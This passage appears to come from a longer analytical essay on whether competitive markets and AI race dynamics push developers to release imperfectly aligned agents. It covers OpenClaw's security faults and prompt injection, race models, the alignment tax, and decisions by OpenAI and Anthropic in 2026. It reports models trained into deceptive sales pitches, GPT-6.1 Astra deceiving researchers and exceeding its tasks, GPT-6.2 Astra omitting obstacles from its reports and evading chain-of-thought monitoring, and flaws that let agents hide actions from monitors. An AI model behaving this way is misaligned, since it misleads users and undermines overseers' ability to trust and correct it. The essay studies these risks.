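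The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The version of Llama with the 6.3-point gain made only 5.7 per cent more misleading pitches. The 14 per cent rise belongs to the version in the table, and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The election figures likewise combine one model's vote gain with the other model's disinformation.

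It is also unclear whether deception caused the success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist election messages still increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

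The study's best evidence about real buyers is a test of Llama's sales pitches on people. They chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, which is close to the result with simulated customers. But they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. The test did not measure whether they would return to a shop after finding out that, for example, a watch case was not silicone as claimed.

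A shop that used such a model would gain some sales at its customers' expense, at least until it faced complaints, returns or a lawsuit. The effect is small and comes from small models, but it supports premise 3 in a way that flattery doesn't, because the buyer could know about the fault, dislike it in principle and still find it profitable. A rival selling a more honest agent would have to persuade the shop that protecting its reputation was worth more than the extra sales.

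### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released in November 2025, is the AI agent most like Gabriel's virus. A user installs it on their own computer and sends it requests through a messaging app. A program called the gateway combines each message with the chat history and a list of permitted tools, and sends the result to a language model. OpenClaw can then run programs and change files on the computer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it works on macOS, Linux and Windows, and with iMessage, WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord.

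OpenClaw worked with things people already had, as Gabriel said Unix did. It was also easy to extend. A "skill" consists of a script and a written description of how to use it, and anyone can upload one to a sharing site called ClawHub. *VeriGrey* (2026) attributes part of OpenClaw's popularity to this site. Companies that sell their own agents often copy or adapt open-source projects of this kind, so OpenClaw's design can spread further than the program itself.

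OpenClaw spread very fast. *ASTELD* (2026), which uses it as a case study, reports that more than 500,000 copies were reachable from the internet. This is only a rough guide to the number of users, because the count may include abandoned experiments and excludes copies that can't be reached from outside.

Security faults appeared just as quickly. Within five months of OpenClaw suddenly becoming popular, public trackers had listed more than 100 warnings about it, nine of them in four days in March 2026. Early versions did not ask for a password when a request came from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to refer to itself, presumably because the request seemed to come from the owner. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), attackers could use this fault to steal passwords and encrypt the victim's disk. The security company Oasis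 found that a malicious web page could take control of OpenClaw while its owner was simply browsing.

The sharing site added another weakness, since OpenClaw can install new skills for itself. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a Cisco study that found at least one vulnerability in 26 per cent of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills, or roughly 8,000. A vulnerability gives attackers an opening, but it doesn't mean the skill's author had bad intentions.

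As with older software, the developers fixed the password fault in later versions, but users have to install those versions themselves. *ASTELD* reports that more than 15,000 of the reachable copies, about 3 per cent, were still open to known methods of running an attacker's code. A patch also can't remove the risk of letting strangers supply skills without removing some of what made OpenClaw popular.

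Gabriel expected a simple first version to be easy to improve. Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework that OpenClaw uses, doubts this holds when agents write the code. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that a human programmer can introduce only so many mistakes in a day, whereas a group of agents can pile up small mistakes until nobody understands the program. He was writing about programming with agents in general, but the warning applies to any product developed this way.

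It isn't clear that any safer rival has displaced OpenClaw or offered the same thing on the same terms. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, works on a separate computer hosted by OpenAI and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase. That is safer for the user's own machine, but it makes ChatGPT Agent a poor substitute for OpenClaw if the user wants an assistant to work on that machine. OpenClaw's source code was also free to read and change. Like Unix, OpenClaw had several advantages at once, and users may have chosen it for those rather than out of indifference to safety.

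Most of the known faults are also not misalignment. The password fault was an ordinary programming mistake that OpenClaw would have had whatever model it used. OpenClaw connects a model, usually trained by another company, to a computer, so a user could run the most carefully aligned model on the market inside an insecure copy of OpenClaw. OpenClaw's popularity therefore shows that many people will accept serious insecurity to get a useful agent early. This supports the part of the argument about planted instructions, where insecurity and misalignment overlap, but not the claim that people would accept an agent with the wrong goals.

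One incident may be closer to misalignment. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) refers to a news report in which a director at Meta said that OpenClaw had deleted her entire inbox. This could have happened without an attacker. But an agent can delete an inbox because it lost track of an instruction, misunderstood one, or was trying to empty the inbox when its owner wanted it sorted. Only the last of these is clearly a wrong goal, and the owner could not tell from the empty inbox which had happened.

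### A careful company that grew

Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, and press reports suggest that its revenue grew faster than OpenAI's in 2026. This might seem surprising if buyers were indifferent to alignment or if alignment work made products uncompetitive.

The comparison is weak evidence. The figures are unaudited, and most are annualised, which means they scale up revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year. When sales are rising quickly, annualised figures from different months are hardly comparable. Growth rates also favour the smaller company. A company that grows from $1 billion to $3 billion has tripled its revenue, while one that grows from $10 billion to $20 billion has only doubled it, despite adding five times as much.

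The two companies' products also differ in ability, price and the customers they attract. A business that bought Claude because it wrote better code would have increased Anthropic's revenue even if it didn't care about alignment. There is also no agreement on which company is more careful. Staufer and colleagues found all eight kinds of safety information only for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But they found documented outside testing for only three agents, two of them OpenAI's. Published information measures openness, and a company can disclose weak precautions or keep strong ones secret.

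Anthropic's growth is evidence against the claim that a company spending heavily on alignment must lose its customers. But testing whether customers prefer the better aligned agent would require selling them two agents that differ in little else. OpenAI came close to doing this by accident in April 2025, when it gave users two versions of the same model at the same price, and users seemed to prefer the flattering one.

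## Whether developers would release it first, and what holds them back

OpenAI doesn't seem to have known how flattering its April 2025 update was when it released it. Accidents like this aren't enough to support premise 4, that developers would release an imperfectly aligned agent. The premise requires developers to skip work they know would make an agent safer, because a rival might otherwise reach customers first.

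### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI in the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Chance gives each team a capability, c, somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses its level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is

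```
score = c − s
```

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

How much a team can gain by skipping precautions depends on µ. If µ is 10, most teams are too far apart in ability for precautions to change the result. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully careful rival by dropping its precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

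Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, and both know this. If enmity is 1, the weaker team has nothing to lose, so it drops all its precautions and scores 1.1. The stronger team can take precautions of only 0.4 before it falls behind, so it wins with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

If enmity is 0.5, the stronger team can take precautions of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.7. To beat that, the weaker team would have to cut its own precautions below 0.4, leaving it less than a 40 per cent chance of success. Losing is worth more to it, because it gets half the value of a rival's success, and the stronger team is 80 per cent likely to succeed. The weaker team therefore has no reason to cut further, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

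Teams may know less than this about one another. Armstrong and colleagues work out the winner's precautions for three cases, where n is the number of teams and any result above 1 counts as 1:

```
no team knows any capability:    s = µ / (e × n)
each team knows only its own:    s = c / (e × n − e + 1)
every team knows all of them:    s = (lead over second team) / e
```

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk of disaster. The table does this for µ = 2.

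| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The zero in the top row comes from a gain and a loss that cancel. Two teams that know nothing each expect to win half the time. If a fully careful team cuts its precautions by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so neither team starts cutting. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose from the extra risk and just as much to gain.

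Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances, and a team that knows its rival is close has to do the same. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but not always. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with the usual result, finding that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

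The market for agents differs from this race in two ways, one that encourages risk-taking and one that discourages it. In the model, a disaster is at least as bad for the team that causes it as losing would be. But a company whose agent harms strangers may prefer a harmful success to a defeat, because the harm is an externality it doesn't pay for. That preference corresponds to an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. The race also has a single finish, whereas a company that comes second with one agent can release a better one a few months later, so it has less reason to take extreme risks with the first.

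### When the leader can still lose

The highest score always wins in this model, so the tiniest lead is worth as much as a huge one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but added luck. Their two competitors are states building a dangerous military technology. If kA and kB are the two scores, the chance that A wins is

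```
exp(m × kA) / (exp(m × kA) + exp(m × kB))
```

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins about 60 per cent of the time if m is 2, and 98 per cent if m is 20.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck matters a great deal, giving up some safety improves the chance of winning only slightly, and few competitors will think it worth the risk. Luck also changes the earlier result about knowledge. Competitors who can see each other's capabilities may cut corners if they find they are close, or relax if they find they are far apart. In all but very decisive races, the second effect is larger, so it is safer for both sides to know everything than for each to know only its own strength. In one of the paper's worked cases, this reverses at an m of about 6, where a competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time.

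Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, partly because Soviet leaders boasted that it was, and the United States rushed to build missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

Which model suits AI agents depends on how decisive the companies think their race is. Several developers sell agents, and customers can often switch between AI models, so a small lead doesn't seem to decide much. If that is right, publishing test results should ease the pressure on developers, whereas under the older model they would do better to keep quiet. But a developer may expect its best AI model to help build the next one, so that a small lead keeps growing. That developer would see the race as decisive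 and would hurry if a rival were close.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's product can also cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, because each side's precautions slow only that side but benefit everyone. The assumption also fits agents better, since customers use all the competing products at the same time.

### Stopping together

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and try to explain it.

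They imagine two firms that keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ruins both depends only on the more advanced firm. Each firm compares the proportional gain in profit from a little more development with the added risk. Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent. If the month also brings a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, the firm carries on whatever its rival does. If the chance is 4 per cent, the firm prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too.

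If each firm can see at once when the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the profit. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and will have no reason to go on alone. If the firms find out too slowly, both may keep racing until the disaster happens, with each acting sensibly given what it expects of the other. The same happens if each thinks the other is probably the kind of firm that never stops. Finding out sooner can even do harm when the firms trust each other only moderately, because each may then wait to see the other stop first.

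The danger in this model comes from developing the technology, not from selling it, so the model applies better to pauses in training than to the release of a flawed agent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a harsher model, in which the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster would hit everyone. The players then race however large the disaster would be, because holding back doesn't protect a player from a disaster its rival causes.

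People playing a game of this kind behave somewhat as the models predict, though not in the way the experimenters expected. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played two-person races. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

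Two of the researchers' predictions did not hold: that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people who disliked risk would play more safely than others. Searching the data for other patterns, the researchers found that players reacted to each other. In their fullest analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Players who were behind also took more risks than players in the lead.

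Patterns found after the planned tests have failed need a new experiment to confirm them. Also, the player who took the risk suffered the setback, so the results can't show how a company behaves when its agents would harm other people.

### What alignment costs

In all of these race models, safety work slows a team down. If alignment work didn't, even a close rival would give a team no reason to cut corners. Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on the size of the alignment tax.

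*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax, for models that reason at length before answering, as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. If performance stays level or improves, the tax is zero.

By that definition, Huang, Hu and colleagues found a heavy tax in *Safety Tax* (2025). They took a published model with 32 billion weights, which another group had already trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One version of the examples used short, immediate refusals, and the other put a longer passage of reasoning before each refusal. They tested the resulting models on three sets of mathematics and science questions, and on 1,000 harmful questions that a model should refuse.

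| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model on short refusals made it almost harmless but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Training it on refusals that included reasoning halved the harmful answers and lowered its reasoning score by 7 points. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so the drawback was almost entirely the lost reasoning ability.

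The drop in scores varied a good deal between models. After training on reasoned refusals, a second model lost only 1 point on the science questions, but its harmful answers also fell by less, from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. A third lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Huang and colleagues suspect that the second model lost so little because the examples came from a model of the same family and resembled its own way of reasoning. They trained only on refusals, whereas a commercial developer would presumably mix in reasoning problems to stop the model from forgetting how to do them.

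They also measured only whether a model refuses harmful requests. That is a poor guide to what developers give up when they train an agent to do what its users intend. Such training can make a product more useful, as it did with InstructGPT.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) claims that better training data removed the tax entirely between two generations of Qwen, a family of published models. The claim rests on the paper's own measure, which counts how many of a model's attention heads (small components of the network) are "cooperative". The paper also compares one generation with the next, so it doesn't directly test what alignment training does to a given model. Other researchers have tried to lower the tax by freezing, during safety training, the weights that matter most for reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists this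 among several methods.

The evidence is mixed. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which models without alignment training beat aligned versions on reasoning tests. But when Chen and colleagues had AI agents repair ten known faults, the agents made most of the measurable improvement in two or three days. For faults that developers can already measure, the tax looks modest and seems to be falling.

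Monitoring an agent as it works costs more than training it to refuse. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring of its most capable models to catch attempts at unauthorised access, data theft and destructive actions. It estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power those models use, according to the Russian news site profile.ru (2026). At that rate, a job that needs 10 dollars of computing costs 2 dollars more every time the agent does it, so a rival that didn't monitor its agents could charge less.

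Testing takes time as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Better training data won't shorten those tests. Nobody knows how much time, money or capability a developer would have to give up to remove an unintended goal that tests don't reveal.

### Liability, regulation and reputation

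A developer can also lose money by cutting corners. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discuss three incentives for competing AI companies to be careful: courts can make them pay for harm, regulators can set rules, and customers can leave a company with a bad reputation. They argue that these incentives may still be too weak, in which case all the companies would be better off if everyone took more care, but none wants to go first. They think cooperation is easier when companies trust one another and none could gain much by failing to cooperate.

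All three restraints work only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the product. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the customer can see the error on a bank statement and complain, sue or leave. But if an agent gives thousands of people slightly self-serving advice, no single customer has much of a case or even knows that there is one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

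With driverless taxis, the restraints have worked about as well as they ever do. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the driverless taxi business.

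Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits. By early 2026 it was the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, with paying passengers in several cities. Its cars have faults too. In December 2025 it recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses.

This result counts against the idea that the hastier product wins, but it is an imperfect test. Waymo wasn't a latecomer, since it had offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix from 2020. It also had a very rich owner. And Cruise went off the road because the state ordered it to, not because passengers rejected it.

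California could do so because the harm happened on a public street, the car's cameras had recorded it, and Cruise needed a permit to operate. When an agent misuses a customer's account, the public can't see the harm, and often only the developer and the customer have the records. No American agency licenses general-purpose agents before their release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several leading developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Much of what regulators control through permits for cars is therefore left to the developers' own judgement.

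### What developers did in 2026

The two developers with the most visible record, OpenAI and Anthropic, moved in both directions during the year.

| When in 2026 | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause development if it lacks adequate safeguards | Faster |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training; Anthropic also reports pausing some | Slower |
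| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra while reporting that its reasoning has become harder to monitor | Faster |
| September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests | Slower |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | Slower |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Faster |

Anthropic's policy change is the clearest support for premise 4. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* follows much the same rule when it knows its rivals' strength, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

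During the year, both companies paused some of their training after models they were testing got into other organisations' computer systems. The pauses set them back somewhat, but they were short. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and cut off the models' internet access.

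OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause spreads only if rivals can see it and believe in it. A company's own announcement gives rivals only weak evidence of a pause.

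OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against premise 4. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. The company had planned to release it in October, but cancelled it while competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers.

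Holding it back cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company still had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. Buyers would also have noticed these faults, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as much as the public.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, less than two months after the cancellation and days before Anthropic's shares went on the market. OpenAI said it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multi-step professional work at a fraction of the cost, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If OpenAI's own score is right, a developer can scrap a flagship model for safety reasons and be competitive again within weeks, a much lighter penalty than in the race models.

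OpenAI's published assessment of the new model's alignment, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less comforting. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. OpenAI had found the cancelled model's reporting to users inadequate, among other problems. Because the assessment compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how many of the cancelled model's problems OpenAI had fixed.

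GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming easier for models to recognise. That isn't certain, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, but the scores can't show whether it does. Two months after cancelling a model that did badly in its tests, OpenAI released one whose good results were harder to trust.
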